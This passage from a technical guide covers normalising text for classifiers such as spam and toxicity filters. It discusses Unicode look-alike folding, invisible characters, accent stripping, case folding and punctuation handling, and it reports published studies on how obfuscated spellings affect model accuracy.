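2. Delete characters that normally have no visible form, such as zero-width characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the replacements may have introduced characters that NFD would split or reorder.

The table also maps "m" to "rn", so "claim" has the skeleton "clairn". The word has the same skeleton when spelled with a Cyrillic "a", so a program that compares skeletons will detect the substitution.

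Skeletons are meant for such comparisons and make poor input for a classifier. A tokeniser would cut "clairn" into meaningless pieces, and the ordinary words "modem" and "modern" would merge because both become "rnodern". The skeleton also fails to undo the disguise in "pr1ze", which becomes "prlze" because the table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase L. The relation is also transitive, so a chain of matches can link strings that hardly resemble each other, as with the connected components in *Robust Encodings*. The Consortium accepts a test that is sometimes too broad because measuring how similar two characters are would need more computation and better data.

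A classifier needs readable words, so its front end should replace look-alike characters with the letters they imitate, using a table that leaves ordinary Latin letters and digits alone. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-picked list of Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised Latin characters. Its AI-text detector caught 97% of texts with look-alike letters at 1% false positives, compared with 11% for a version that received such texts uncleaned.

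The full table can still help as an index. A developer could compute the skeleton of every vocabulary word once, then look for a vocabulary word with the same skeleton whenever a word contains unexpected letters. This would change the disguised "claim" back to "claim". For the few skeletons that several words share, the front end would have to choose by frequency or context.

### Folding in text that uses other alphabets

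Folding look-alike letters into Latin ones damages undisguised words in Russian or Greek text. Every letter in the Russian word "сор" (litter) has a Latin look-alike, so folding turns it into the English word "cop". "Работа" (work) becomes a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters, which is the kind of string that folding is meant to repair and that a tokeniser trained on Russian has probably never seen.

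Folding by shape also differs from romanisation, which spells another script in Latin letters by sound and would turn "работа" into "rabota". *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) points out that romanisation loses information too, since several letters of the original script can map to the same Latin letters. But romanisation spells each word consistently, so a multilingual model can learn from the result.

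A safer rule is to fold only strings that mix scripts. Under the Unicode Consortium's test, a string is mixed if no script contains all its characters. Digits and punctuation count as belonging to every script, and the combination of scripts that Japanese normally uses counts as one. "Paypal" with a Cyrillic "a" is mixed because no script contains both that letter and "p". "Сор" is purely Cyrillic, so the front end does not fold it.

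The rule misses words that a sender writes entirely in another alphabet, such as "scope" spelled with five Cyrillic letters. The Unicode Consortium expects that flagging every word with a full double in another script would also catch many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. For domain names, it suggests considering the context. The Cyrillic double of "circle" is plausible before the Russian ending .рф but suspicious before .com. A mail filter could similarly fold a purely Cyrillic word only if the surrounding words are Latin.

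Folding can also garble words that mix scripts for legitimate reasons. Russian writes "SIM card" as "SIM-карта", scientists write "α-helix", and a café might call itself "КофеBar" (an invented name). Splitting at hyphens before checking for mixed scripts protects the first two, since each part then has a single script, but the café's name would still be garbled. A list of known names would help, as would giving the classifier both the original and the folded spelling. Mady and colleagues tested only English text and leave open whether their clean-up works in other scripts, so the developer of a service with many Russian or Greek users has to measure how much harm folding does.

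### Invisible characters

Mady and colleagues delete every character in Unicode's category Cf, the format characters, which include zero-width characters and the marks that control text direction. In English prose, deleting them is nearly always harmless, and it rejoins words that a sender has split with an invisible character. Some characters that can be invisible are outside this category, such as variation selectors, which choose between two styles of a character. The skeleton procedure deletes those too, because it uses a broader Unicode property for characters that software can ignore in display.

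Deleting format characters can lose information, because some of them affect how text is displayed. The zero-width joiner, U+200D, is used to combine the characters on either side of it. The rainbow flag emoji is encoded as a white flag, a joiner and a rainbow, usually with a variation selector after the white flag. If the joiner is deleted, a hate-speech classifier receives a white flag and a rainbow as separate symbols and may miss what the comment is about. Deleting joiners also splits many emoji for families and professions into separate symbols.

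In some scripts, the same invisible characters affect spelling. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, a string of letters that means "names" changes to mean "a letter" when a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) is added before its last two letters. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without a non-joiner. In Sinhala, the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner, and readers find the form without it unacceptable.

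The remedy is to look at the neighbouring characters. For identifiers such as user names, the Consortium allows joiners and non-joiners only where they can make a visible difference, for example between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. The same rules would suit a classifier, with an exception for emoji. Neither character has any use between two Latin letters, so the front end can delete one hidden inside the word "prize". These checks take little time because the characters are rare. The rules leave some gaps. In Tamil, according to the Consortium, most of the sequences they allow still look the same with and without the joiner.

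### The order of the steps

The pipeline that Mady and colleagues describe folds look-alikes, applies a normal form, removes format characters and finally collapses runs of spaces into one. Here is that order on a short example, with NFKC as the normal form and the invisible characters in brackets:

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Input, with a Cyrillic "i" | ＦＲＥＥ[no-break space][space]prі[zero-width space]ze |
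| Fold look-alikes | ＦＲＥＥ[no-break space][space]pri[zero-width space]ze |
| Apply NFKC | FREE[space][space]pri[zero-width space]ze |
| Remove format characters | FREE[space][space]prize |
| Collapse spaces | FREE prize |

Folding comes before NFC because it can create pairs of letters and accents that NFC can then combine. Unicode has no single code point for a Cyrillic "a" with an acute accent, so NFC leaves the letter and the accent separate. Once folding has made the letter Latin, NFC can combine them into "á". If NFC ran first, the text would keep a two-code-point "á" that doesn't match the usual one. A folding table that lists only the bare "і" will also miss the Ukrainian "ї", which is a single code point. The table must include such accented letters, or the front end must apply NFD before folding, as the skeleton procedure does.

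Folding should also precede lowercasing. The Cyrillic capital "В" looks like a Latin "B", but its lowercase form "в" doesn't look like "b", so lowercasing removes the resemblance that the table is based on. For this reason Ergo, a chat server that checks for imitation nicknames, computes skeletons before changing case.

The choice of table matters too, because a table for rewriting text should differ from one for comparing shapes. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, compares the official table with NFKC. The table maps the old-fashioned long s, "ſ", to "f", which it resembles, while NFKC turns it into "s". The other 30 conflicts concern stylised versions of the capital I and of the digits 0 and 1. If the front end applies the raw table before NFKC, "teſt" becomes "teft". Dropping every entry that NFKC already handles removes the conflict and shrinks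 the table from about 1,400 Latin look-alikes to 613. In a follow-up, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo retracted the claim that the 31 entries are wrong, because they describe appearance correctly and a skeleton comparison needs them.

Format characters can be removed after normalisation, but removing them may leave the text no longer in normal form. If a zero-width space separates an "e" from its combining accent, NFC can't combine the two, and deleting the space leaves them side by side in decomposed form. Running NFC again fixes this and takes almost no extra time. Spaces are cleaned up last because NFKC turns no-break spaces into ordinary ones, and deleting an invisible character can bring two spaces together.

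The developer should also save the version of the table with the classifier, because an update could change the tokens a finished model receives. The Consortium guarantees that the normal forms of existing characters won't change, but it makes no such promise for skeletons.

### Stripping accents

Software strips accents by converting text to NFD, deleting every code point in the category Mn (non-spacing marks), and recomposing the rest with NFC. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024), which argues for keeping accents, describes the first two steps and notes that Hugging Face's tokenising library does the same. Stripping turns "résumé" into "resume", which many English speakers write anyway. It also turns "prízé" back into "prize" when a sender has added accents to hide the word. In other languages, stripping accents can change a word's meaning.

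| Word | What NFD does | After stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish "año" (year) | ñ → n + U+0303 | "ano" (anus) |
| Polish "żądanie" (demand) | ż → z + U+0307, ą → a + U+0328 | "zadanie" (task) |
| Vietnamese "mà" (but) | à → a + U+0300 | "ma" (ghost) |
| Hindi "कुल", kul (total) | The vowel sign U+0941 is already separate | "कल", kal (yesterday or tomorrow) |
| Polish "łódź" (boat) | ó and ź split, ł stays U+0142 | "łodz" |
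| Danish "øl" (beer) | ø stays U+00F8 | "øl" |

In the Spanish example, a toxicity detector could react to the word for "year". In Vietnamese, accents mark both vowels and tones, and "má" (mother) also becomes "ma". *A Survey on Vietnamese Document Analysis and Recognition* (2025) illustrates this with the same three words. Mn also contains many Indian vowel signs, as the Hindi example shows. For Japanese, nishio found in *Why Google Bert's tokenizer can get muddled sounds* that BERT's procedure deletes the small mark that turns "te" into "de", so "moderu" (model) becomes "moteru".

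The last two rows of the table show letters that stripping misses. Unicode doesn't decompose "ł" or "ø", where the extra stroke runs through the letter, so stripping fails at its main purpose in Polish. Someone without a Polish keyboard types "lodz", but the front end turns the correct "łódź" into "łodz", so the two spellings still don't match. Merging them requires an extra table for such letters, which also merges "łaska" (grace) with "laska" (stick).

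*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) tested already trained models on input with the accents removed. This did more damage than any of the paper's other linguistic edits. Averaged over 12 evaluation settings, 11.73% of all predictions by the model JEV changed from correct to incorrect, compared with 23.33% for Quyet and 27.95% for LAYA. GLiNER's rate was 19.83%, but it was this low partly because the model gave nearly every text the same label in several settings.

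These figures apply whether writers omit accents or developers strip them before passing messages to a model trained on accented text, because the model receives the same input either way. However, a stripping step affects every message. Training the model on stripped text would match its training text to its input, but it would still have to use context to tell "ghost", "mother" and "but" apart.

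Stripping accents in only one part of a system doesn't make it robust either. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, tested a Czech system for grammatical analysis that included a BERT model which ignores accents. They expected the system to cope with unaccented text. It did better than a version without BERT, but its performance still fell severely, especially at finding the dictionary forms of words. They attribute the drop to the system's other word and character representations, which distinguished accented letters.

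A front end can restore missing accents instead of removing accents from all texts. *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language* (2021) trains a separate model for each of 12 languages to predict which accents each token needs. In nine of the languages, the models restored a significantly higher share of words correctly than the previous best system. Restoration keeps words like "mà" and "má" distinct, but it adds another model to run, and a short comment may not contain enough context for a good guess.

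Stripping the optional vowel marks of Arabic and Hebrew is easier to justify, since everyday writing mostly omits them. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* found that the tokenisers of LLaMA, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa produced two to four times as many tokens for sample texts in these languages when the marks were included. The paper counts this as a weakness of the tokenisers. But for someone who has to use one of them, removing the optional marks makes unusual text more like the text the model was trained on.

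Pretrained models often come with accent stripping already switched on or off. According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, accent stripping in BERT's normaliser follows the lowercase setting unless the developer specifies otherwise, as in Google's original. Uncased BERT models and the many sentence-embedding models derived from them therefore strip accents by default, while cased models keep them. In an example on Hugging Face's forum, *Why multilingual BERT tokenizer doesn't remove accent markers?*, the cased multilingual version keeps both accents in "résumé". The German model *bert-base-german-uncased* from voize explicitly turns stripping on, so it receives "schön" (beautiful) as "schon" (already).

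Developers should keep the lowercasing and accent-stripping settings that a pretrained model came with. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, the documentation of an open-source language toolkit, states that uncased models require lowercasing and cased models must not have it, and that accent stripping follows the lowercasing setting by default. An uncased model with accent stripping is a reasonable choice for an English-only filter. For Vietnamese, Polish or Hindi, choosing a model that keeps accents is better than turning off stripping in a model trained without them.

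### Chinese, where letter tables don't apply

Chinese writers can disguise a character by splitting it into its visible parts. "加" (add) consists of "力" (strength) and "口" (mouth), so a reader will recognise "力口" as a stretched version of it. The parts can also come from another script, as in "カロ", two Japanese katakana signs with nearly the same shapes. A letter table that replaces single characters can't undo this, because two characters now stand for one. A rule that rejoined the parts would damage ordinary text. For example, it would turn "女子", a common word for "woman", into "好" (good).

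In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models handle such writing. They took 980 Chinese texts from three existing collections of toxic and harmless posts, labelled each as hostile to a group, abusive in another way, benign or dependent on context, and marked the words that decided the label. They then disguised only those words, only the surrounding words, or both. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the original and disguised versions as text and, if they could read images, also as pictures. This produced 176,916 paired comparisons.

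Two annotators saw 572 disguised characters without context and identified the original in 99.13% of cases. This figure is more reliable for split characters than for those with foreign parts, because the percentages for the two types imply that only about one in twenty used foreign parts.

The models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful texts and wrongly called 4.7 points more of the other texts harmful. They also got wrong 24.3% of the decisions that they had got right on the original text. Accuracy over the four labels fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. If the models were about 65% accurate on the originals, as they were on a balanced subset of 157 texts, roughly 16% of all decisions went from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. This suggests that many judgements were close calls. The annotators also often disagreed about the labels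 before they settled them together.

Disguising the decisive words lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, disguising the surrounding words by 2.1, and disguising both by 8.5. The decisive and surrounding words had about the same number of changes, so the difference comes from where the changes were made. On the balanced subset, models that received text kept 83.6% of their correct decisions when characters were split and 76.2% when the parts came from other scripts. Models that received pictures instead did worse on the split characters, keeping 78.1%, than on the parts from other scripts, where they kept 80.7%. Since the katakana forms look just as odd in a picture, they are probably harder as text largely because of their code points and tokens, though the picture test included fewer models.

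Warning models in the prompt that the text might contain disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to copy out each text and write down its intended message. In 26.5% to 38.9% of cases, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the answers, a model did both well enough but still chose the wrong label, so better reading alone wouldn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues advise against treating odd characters by themselves as a warning sign, since they also occur in dialect writing and playful typography.

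## Lowercasing and removing punctuation

After the character clean-up described so far, "FREE", "free" and "fr.ee" are still different strings. Lowercasing merges the first two, and deleting punctuation merges the third with them. Developers relied on both steps long before neural networks, because a model that counts words needs a separate weight for every spelling. But capitals and punctuation also carry information, and a pretrained transformer has usually learned to use it.

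### Case folding, German and Turkish

Lowercasing changes text in scripts that have capitals, such as Latin, Greek, Cyrillic and Armenian, but not Arabic, Chinese or Hindi text. *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2021), guidance from the web standards body W3C, distinguishes lowercasing from case folding, which is meant to make texts identical if they differ only in case.

Lowercasing and case folding give the same result for English but differ for German, as UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* shows with the word for "street". Python's ordinary lowercasing turns "STRASSE" into "strasse" but leaves the "ß" in "Straße", so the two spellings don't match. Full case folding replaces "ß" with "ss", which turns both into "strasse". A simpler version of case folding, for software that can't let a string grow longer, keeps the "ß".

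Case folding turns "ß" into "ss", which can't be undone because the original may have had either. "Buße" (penance) and "Busse" (buses) both become "busse". Folding does make German spelling match Swiss spelling, which doesn't use "ß". For a pretrained German model, folding is probably a mistake, since the model learned from text that spells "Straße" with "ß".

Turkish has a dotted i, written "İ" and "i", and a dotless one, written "I" and "ı". The city name Diyarbakır, W3C's example, contains both. Unicode's *tr_Lower.txt*, a file of lowercasing rules for Turkish, turns "I" into "ı". The default rules turn it into "i", which changes "ILIK" (lukewarm) into "ilik" (marrow). They also turn "İ" into an "i" followed by a combining dot, which doesn't match an ordinary "i".

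| Input | Default lowercasing | Full case folding | Turkish lowercasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREE | free | free | free |
| Straße | straße | strasse | straße |
| STRASSE | strasse | strasse | strasse |
| DİYARBAKIR | diyarbakir, with an extra combining dot after the first "i" | same as default | diyarbakır |
| PRIZE | prize | prize | prıze |

The last row shows the opposite error, Turkish rules applied to English. Some programming languages pick the rules from the computer's language setting, so the same filter could work on one server and mishandle every capital "I" on another. Naming the language explicitly is safer. The library documented in HexDocs' *Unicode.String.Case.Folding* takes the language as an option. According to the same page, folding doesn't remove accents, so "ü" doesn't become "u".

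### What capitals tell a classifier

Lowercasing merges "US" with "us" and "Polish" with "polish". Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, give the example "Your band sounds like Rolling Stones", which in lower case could mean that the band sounds like stones rolling. But lowercasing also merges a stray "houSe" with "house". A model trained from scratch would otherwise treat "houSe" as a separate and very rare word.

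Lowercasing also removes capitals used for emphasis, but a word-count model can keep that signal as a separate feature. In "Claim your FREE prize now!", 5 of the 21 letters are capitals. If the preprocessing step records that proportion, 0.24, before lowercasing, the classifier can learn a weight for it, while "FREE" and "free" still share one weight.

A pretrained model comes with the decision already made. An uncased model lowercases all text, both in pretraining and in use. A cased model keeps capitals and has separate vocabulary entries for forms that were common in its training data. These splits are examples, since real ones depend on the vocabulary:

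| Input | Cased subword tokeniser | Uncased subword tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| free prize | free · prize | free · prize |
| Free prize | Free · prize | free · prize |
| FREE PRIZE | FREE · PR · I · ZE | free · prize |
| fReE pRiZe | f · Re · E · p · Ri · Z · e | free · prize |

The cased model has different embeddings for "Free" and "free", but both appear often enough in its training data for it to learn that they mean nearly the same. "PRIZE" is rarer, and the tokeniser splits it into fragments, much as it does "pr1ze". The uncased model receives identical tokens in all four rows, so changing case cannot affect its output.

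*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) compared the rankings that CLIP models, which match text with images, returned for a query before and after small edits. Most of the models normalise case internally, so they returned identical rankings for queries in capitals and in lower case.

### Deleting a mark or replacing it with a space

Deleting a punctuation mark joins the characters on either side of it, while replacing it with a space separates them.

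| Input | Mark deleted | Mark replaced with a space |
|---|---|---|
| pri.ze | prize | pri ze |
| good.Bad | goodBad | good Bad |
| don't | dont | don t |
| we'll | well | we ll |
| 3.5 | 35 | 3 5 |
| :) | nothing left | only spaces left |

Deleting punctuation turns "pri.ze" back into "prize", but it also joins two words when the writer forgot the space after a full stop, as in "good.Bad". Replacing punctuation with a space keeps those words separate but turns "pri.ze" into "pri ze", which a later step has to rejoin.

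The front end can decide whether to delete each punctuation mark or replace it with a space by looking up both results in a word list. It deletes the full stop in "pri.ze" because "prize" is a word and "pri" and "ze" aren't. It puts a space between "good" and "bad" because both are words and "goodbad" isn't. The list should contain whole words, because a subword vocabulary may well include a fragment like "pri". A few cases remain ambiguous, such as "Now.Here", which could be "nowhere" or the end of one sentence and the start of the next. The capital H suggests a new sentence, which is a reason to handle punctuation before lowercasing.

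Leaving punctuation in place also changes the tokens a classifier receives. BERT's tokeniser cuts at punctuation, so it splits "pri.ze" into at least three tokens. A tokeniser that cuts only at spaces, like the one Siino and colleagues used for their word-count models, treats "sure???" as a different word from "sure". A model that uses such a tokeniser needs punctuation separated from the words, even if it keeps the punctuation.

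Removing punctuation can damage contractions, many of which contain a negation. Deleting the apostrophe turns "don't" into "dont", which does little harm because many people type it that way and a model can learn it as a word. But deletion also merges "we'll" with "well" and "she'll" with "shell". Replacing the apostrophe with a space is riskier for negations, because it produces "don t". If a later step drops very common or very short words, "I don't like it" may shrink to "like". Expanding contractions first, so that "don't" becomes "do not", avoids both problems. The list of contractions has to cover the curly apostrophe (U+2019) that phones often insert, because NFKC doesn't convert it to the straight one.

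Emoticons consist entirely of punctuation, so either method removes them. Siino and colleagues describe front ends that first replace ":)" with "happy" and ":-(" with "sad", though they note that an ironic sad face under good news would then mislead the classifier. Other front ends replace "!!!" with a tag such as "multiExclamation". In the example spam filter, a single exclamation mark had a weight of 0.3, so removing it lowers z from 1.5 to 1.2 and the score from 0.82 to 0.77. The filter still flags the prize message, but a message closer to the threshold could get through.

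### Effects on ordinary accuracy

Early comparisons gave mixed results. According to Siino and colleagues, Uysal and Gunal (2014) reported that lowercasing improved classification. Symeonidis, Effrosynidis and Arampatzis (2018) found that deleting punctuation didn't help on tweets but expanding contractions did. Kurniasih and Manik (2022) classified 3,217 Indonesian reports with neural networks built on BERT, and cleaning the text made almost no difference to most of the networks.

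Siino and colleagues' own experiments are the broadest of these comparisons. They tested three word-count models, three neural networks trained from scratch and three pretrained transformers. The four datasets covered film reviews, patronising language in news articles, Twitter users who had or hadn't shared fake news, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The cleaning steps were lowercasing, removing stop words (very common words such as "of" and "the") and stemming, which cuts words to a common stem ("colors" becomes "color"). They tried the steps alone and in every combination and order, but didn't test removing punctuation.

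The headline result is a gap of up to 25% between the best and worst cleaning for XLNet, one of the transformers, on film reviews. In the detailed results, the gap is 24.1 points, from 88.6% accuracy with stop words removed to 64.5% after stemming, lowercasing and stop-word removal, in that order. Lowercasing explains little of this gap, since on its own it lowered XLNet's accuracy only from 88.5% to 88.1%. The 64.5% is the median of five training runs, at least one of which differed from it by 18 points. With the same three steps in other orders, XLNet scored between 78.2% and 83.7%, so the worst figure is probably largely due to unstable training.

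The effect of lowercasing alone was much smaller. These are the changes in percentage points compared with untouched text:

| Model | Film reviews | Patronising language | Fake-news sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Support vector machine (word counts) | −0.4 | −3.3 | +3.5 |
| Logistic regression (word counts) | +0.3 | −2.5 | +1.0 |
| Simple neural network | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
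| Convolutional network | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Recurrent network | −0.4 | +0.3 | +2.5 |
| RoBERTa | −0.7 | −1.8 | −4.0 |
| XLNet | −0.4 | −0.8 | +2.5 |
| ELECTRA | +0.7 | +0.7 | +8.5 |

On the film reviews, the largest dataset, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points. The fake-news test had only 200 users, so even RoBERTa's 4-point loss amounts to eight users. The newsgroup results are uninformative because the word-count models were right only 2% to 16% of the time, and random guessing among the 20 topics would be right 5% of the time.

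ELECTRA's gains look odd, because its released models are uncased and already lowercase the text, so lowercasing it beforehand should change nothing. The differences may be chance, since ELECTRA's runs on the uncleaned fake-news data varied by up to 9 points from their median. Or the software's lowercase setting may have been off. Every capitalised word would then have become an unknown token, because an uncased vocabulary has no capital letters.

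Siino and colleagues conclude that leaving the text untouched is rarely the best choice, but this is weak evidence for cleaning. They compared 16 options, so untouched text would come first only about one time in 16 even if all the options were equally good.

Later studies also found small effects. *Oldies but Goldies* (2025) classified Romanian texts by their character n-grams, which are runs of two to five characters. Across six kinds of classifier, lowercasing usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points and never by more than 3.1, and accuracy was slightly higher for lowercase text.

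*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 large language models on 500 requests to a voice assistant. The models had to name the type of request without any training examples. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, removing punctuation changed accuracy by less than 2 points, while typos lowered it by more than 10 points for some models and by 25.9 for one. Lowercasing did not change the accuracy of any of the 28, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case, so this result is not good evidence that case doesn't matter.

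### Resistance to changed case

Converting text to capitals reduces a cased model's accuracy far more than converting it to lowercase. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested three versions of Laya on sorting 195 customer-support messages into 12 topics. Laya is a small open model that is built on the ModernBERT transformer and chooses among written options. For comparison, they trained a TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and short strings of characters and gives rarer ones more weight. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

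| Text | Laya, main version | Laya, second version | Laya, trained on these topics | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.3 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 88.2 |
| All capitals | 47.2 | 43.6 | 76.9 | 88.2 |
| Lower case, no exclamation marks | 73.8 | 75.9 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 73.8 | 70.3 | 90.8 | 89.2 |

The transformer lost 16 to 31 points when the text was all in capitals. The TF-IDF classifier lost none, presumably because its front end lowercases all text. Lowercase text hardly affected either kind of model, which is unsurprising, since people often type without capitals and pretraining data includes plenty of such text.

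Lowercasing would also defend against changes of case, because an English message and its copy in capitals become the same text. A front end that lowercased everything and dropped exclamation marks would therefore have kept Laya at the accuracy in the table's third row, whatever the sender did to the case. The main version would have scored 73.8% instead of 47.2% on shouted messages. The test is small, though, and a language model wrote the messages, so they may contain less meaningful capitalisation than real mail.

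*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) found a similar weakness in general language models. When the researchers put test questions in capitals, a model with an ordinary subword tokeniser lost three times as much accuracy as one that builds its words from bytes.

### Resistance to inserted punctuation

Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, measured how a few punctuation marks inserted inside words affect a classifier. Their search ranks the words in a text by how much the classifier's score changes when each is left out. It then tries a mark at different positions inside the most important word, keeps the version that lowers the score most, and repeats this with the next word until the classifier's decision changes.

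On short film reviews, an uncased BERT model was 83.8% accurate. The search reduced this to 18.4% using full stops or commas, 19.6% using apostrophes and 33.4% using hyphens. When it could use both hyphens and apostrophes, it changed 18% of the words, or three to four in a typical review. This model already lowercases its input, but that does not protect it here.

People cope with inserted punctuation much better than classifiers do. In a small reading test with heavily altered words, two readers read 63 words a minute with inserted apostrophes, compared with 87 for unaltered words and 7 with inserted letters. A sender can therefore use punctuation heavily and still be understood.

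Formento and colleagues then tried several defences on the same BERT model:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | Insert any mark |
| Strip marks inside words, except hyphens and apostrophes | 83.8% | Insert hyphens or apostrophes |
| Strip all marks inside words | 82.6% | Add a space next to the mark |
| Strip all punctuation | 81.2% | Split words with spaces |

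Stripping all punctuation lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, to 81.2%, but fully protects against inserted punctuation marks. It gives perfect stability against these edits, in the sense of *Robust Encodings*, so robust accuracy is also 81.2%. Formento and colleagues call the result secure, but that holds only if the attacker leaves the spaces alone, since "Pri. ze" becomes "pri ze" and the word remains split.

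Much of the 2.6-point loss came from giving unpunctuated text to a model that had learned from punctuated text. After further training on unpunctuated text, the model reached 84.7% accuracy, only 0.6 points below a model given the same amount of further training on punctuated text. Keeping the punctuation and adding attacked examples to the training data helped much less, raising accuracy from 17.0% to 23.4% under apostrophe attacks and from 29.4% to 36.8% under hyphen attacks.

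Removing punctuation could reduce accuracy more on other datasets and tasks. The reviews in this dataset have spaces around their full stops, so deleting the stops never joins words from adjacent sentences, as it would in hastily typed comments. Telling good reviews from bad ones also depends little on punctuation. Ek, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), cited by Formento and colleagues, found that neural models were worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another without punctuation.

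### When each step is worth its cost

Lowercasing is a sensible default for a word-count model. It gives a word the same weight however it is capitalised, so changes of case don't affect the word counts, and its average effect on ordinary accuracy is close to zero. It is still worth checking on the task at hand, because the losses on patronising language were 2.5 and 3.3 points. The share of capitals should stay as a separate feature.

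Punctuation needs more selective treatment in such a model. The front end should separate marks from words, delete marks inside a word when the result is in the word list, and keep exclamation marks and emoticons as separate tokens. Deleting all punctuation gains little, since a useless mark ends up with a weight near zero.

With a pretrained transformer, the main choice is between a cased and an uncased model. An uncased model is simpler when text often has all or odd capitals and names matter little, as in much spam. A cased model suits tasks that depend on names. Lowercasing only text with unusual capitals, such as a message entirely in capitals or a word like "PrIzE", could protect a cased model while leaving "US" unchanged in an ordinary sentence. Such a rule needs exceptions for names like "iPhone", and none of these studies tested this approach.

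Heavier cleaning does little to help a transformer. *Predicting known Vulnerabilities from Attack News* (2026), which matches news reports of cyberattacks to a public list of software flaws, makes a common compromise. It lowercases the text and removes web addresses and citations, but keeps stop words and word endings because transformers use them to follow sentence structure.

Whether to strip punctuation for a transformer depends on how much of the input comes from attackers. If all errors count equally, Formento and colleagues' figures for full stops imply that stripping without retraining reduces total errors once about 4% of texts come from an attacker who searches as thoroughly as theirs. With retraining, the threshold falls to about 1%, if the retrained model would otherwise be just as fragile. Most senders can't see the filter's scores and would do less damage, which raises both thresholds.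 For ordinary comments or mail, it is better to start by deleting only the marks that split a known word, because this leaves contractions, emoticons and sentence boundaries intact.

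## Repairing split words, repeated letters and digits used as letters

Deleting the full stop restores "pri.ze", but "p r i z e", "priiize" and "pr1ze" have no punctuation to delete. To restore them, a front end has to join separated letters, drop repeated letters and replace digits with letters. These rules can also damage initials, double letters and prices in ordinary text.

### Joining letters separated by spaces

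The basic rule joins any run of single characters separated by spaces, so "claim your p r i z e now" becomes "claim your prize now". Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, apply it to whole Facebook posts. They then remove any character that alternates with the letters of a word, such as the hyphen in "p-r-i-z-e". The character must appear at least twice, so this step skips words of fewer than three letters.

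Once every letter stands alone, the spaces no longer show where words begin. "I a m here" becomes "Iam here", and "p r i z e n o w" becomes "prizenow". A front end with a word list can split these strings again, though "n o w h e r e" stays ambiguous. The rule also joins letters that should stay separate. It turns "J R R Tolkien" into "JRR Tolkien" and "plan B a week later" into "plan Ba week later". Requiring at least three characters prevents the second error, and requiring the joined letters to form known words prevents the first. Initials that spell a word, as in "P A T Jones", would still merge.

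"Pri ze" needs a different rule, because its pieces have more than one letter. The front end can join two neighbouring pieces if the result is a word and at least one of them isn't. That rule misses "car pet", but joining two words whenever they form a third word would damage far more text than it repaired.

### Collapsing repeated letters

Reducing every run of a repeated letter to a single letter turns "priiize" into "prize", but also "good" into "god" and "loose" into "lose". Almost no English word has the same letter three times in a row, so a safer rule changes only runs of three or more and tries both one and two letters in their place. For "priiize", the candidates are "prize" and "priize", and only "prize" is in a word list. For "goood", the candidates "god" and "good" are both words, so the front end has to choose by frequency or context. A word with several long runs has more candidates.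 "Hellllooooo" has four, of which only "hello" is likely to be in the list.

The rule needs exceptions for "www", "AAA batteries" and "World War III", and it must leave digits alone, or "1000" would become "10". It also misses "prrize" unless the front end tries shortening repeated letters in every word missing from its word list.

Another option is to represent each word by the set of its letters, which ignores repetition and order but also merges different words. Bhalerao and colleagues found that 312,790 of the 466,551 words in their English dictionary shared a set with at least one other word.

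Ordinary spelling correctors handle repeated letters badly. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that these correctors usually look for known words within a fixed number of edits, and each extra letter adds an edit. "Priiiiize" is four edits away from "prize", but a rule that collapses repeated letters restores it however many there are.

### Turning digits and symbols back into letters

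*thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) presents a detector of toxic chat in online games that uses a fixed table to replace characters with letters, including 1 with i, 3 with e, 4 with a, 5 with s, 7 with t and the dollar sign with s. The table turns "pr1ze" into "prize", but applying it to every character of a message would also turn "iPhone 15" into "iPhone is", "$5" into "ss" and the gaming term "1v1" into "ivi".

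Changing a digit to a letter only when it has letters on both sides protects all three, as well as "MP3", but misses a disguise at the edge of a word, such as "5ale". A word list allows a broader rule, which replaces a digit wherever it touches a letter and keeps the result only if it is on the list. This rule still wrongly changes some product codes, such as "B3D", which becomes "bed".

One digit can also stand for several letters. In the table that *Broken-Token* (2025) uses to generate disguised text, 1 replaces both i and l. A rule that always changes 1 to i turns "c1aim" into "ciaim". Trying both letters restores "claim", but "fa1l" could still be "fail" or "fall".

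### Protecting addresses and numbers

A front end can avoid much of this damage by finding web addresses, email addresses and numbers first and exempting them from repair. It swaps each protected span for a placeholder, applies the rules to the rest and puts the original back. The order matters when a message combines several disguises:

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Input | Your p r 1 1 1 z e of $1,500 is at shop4all.example |
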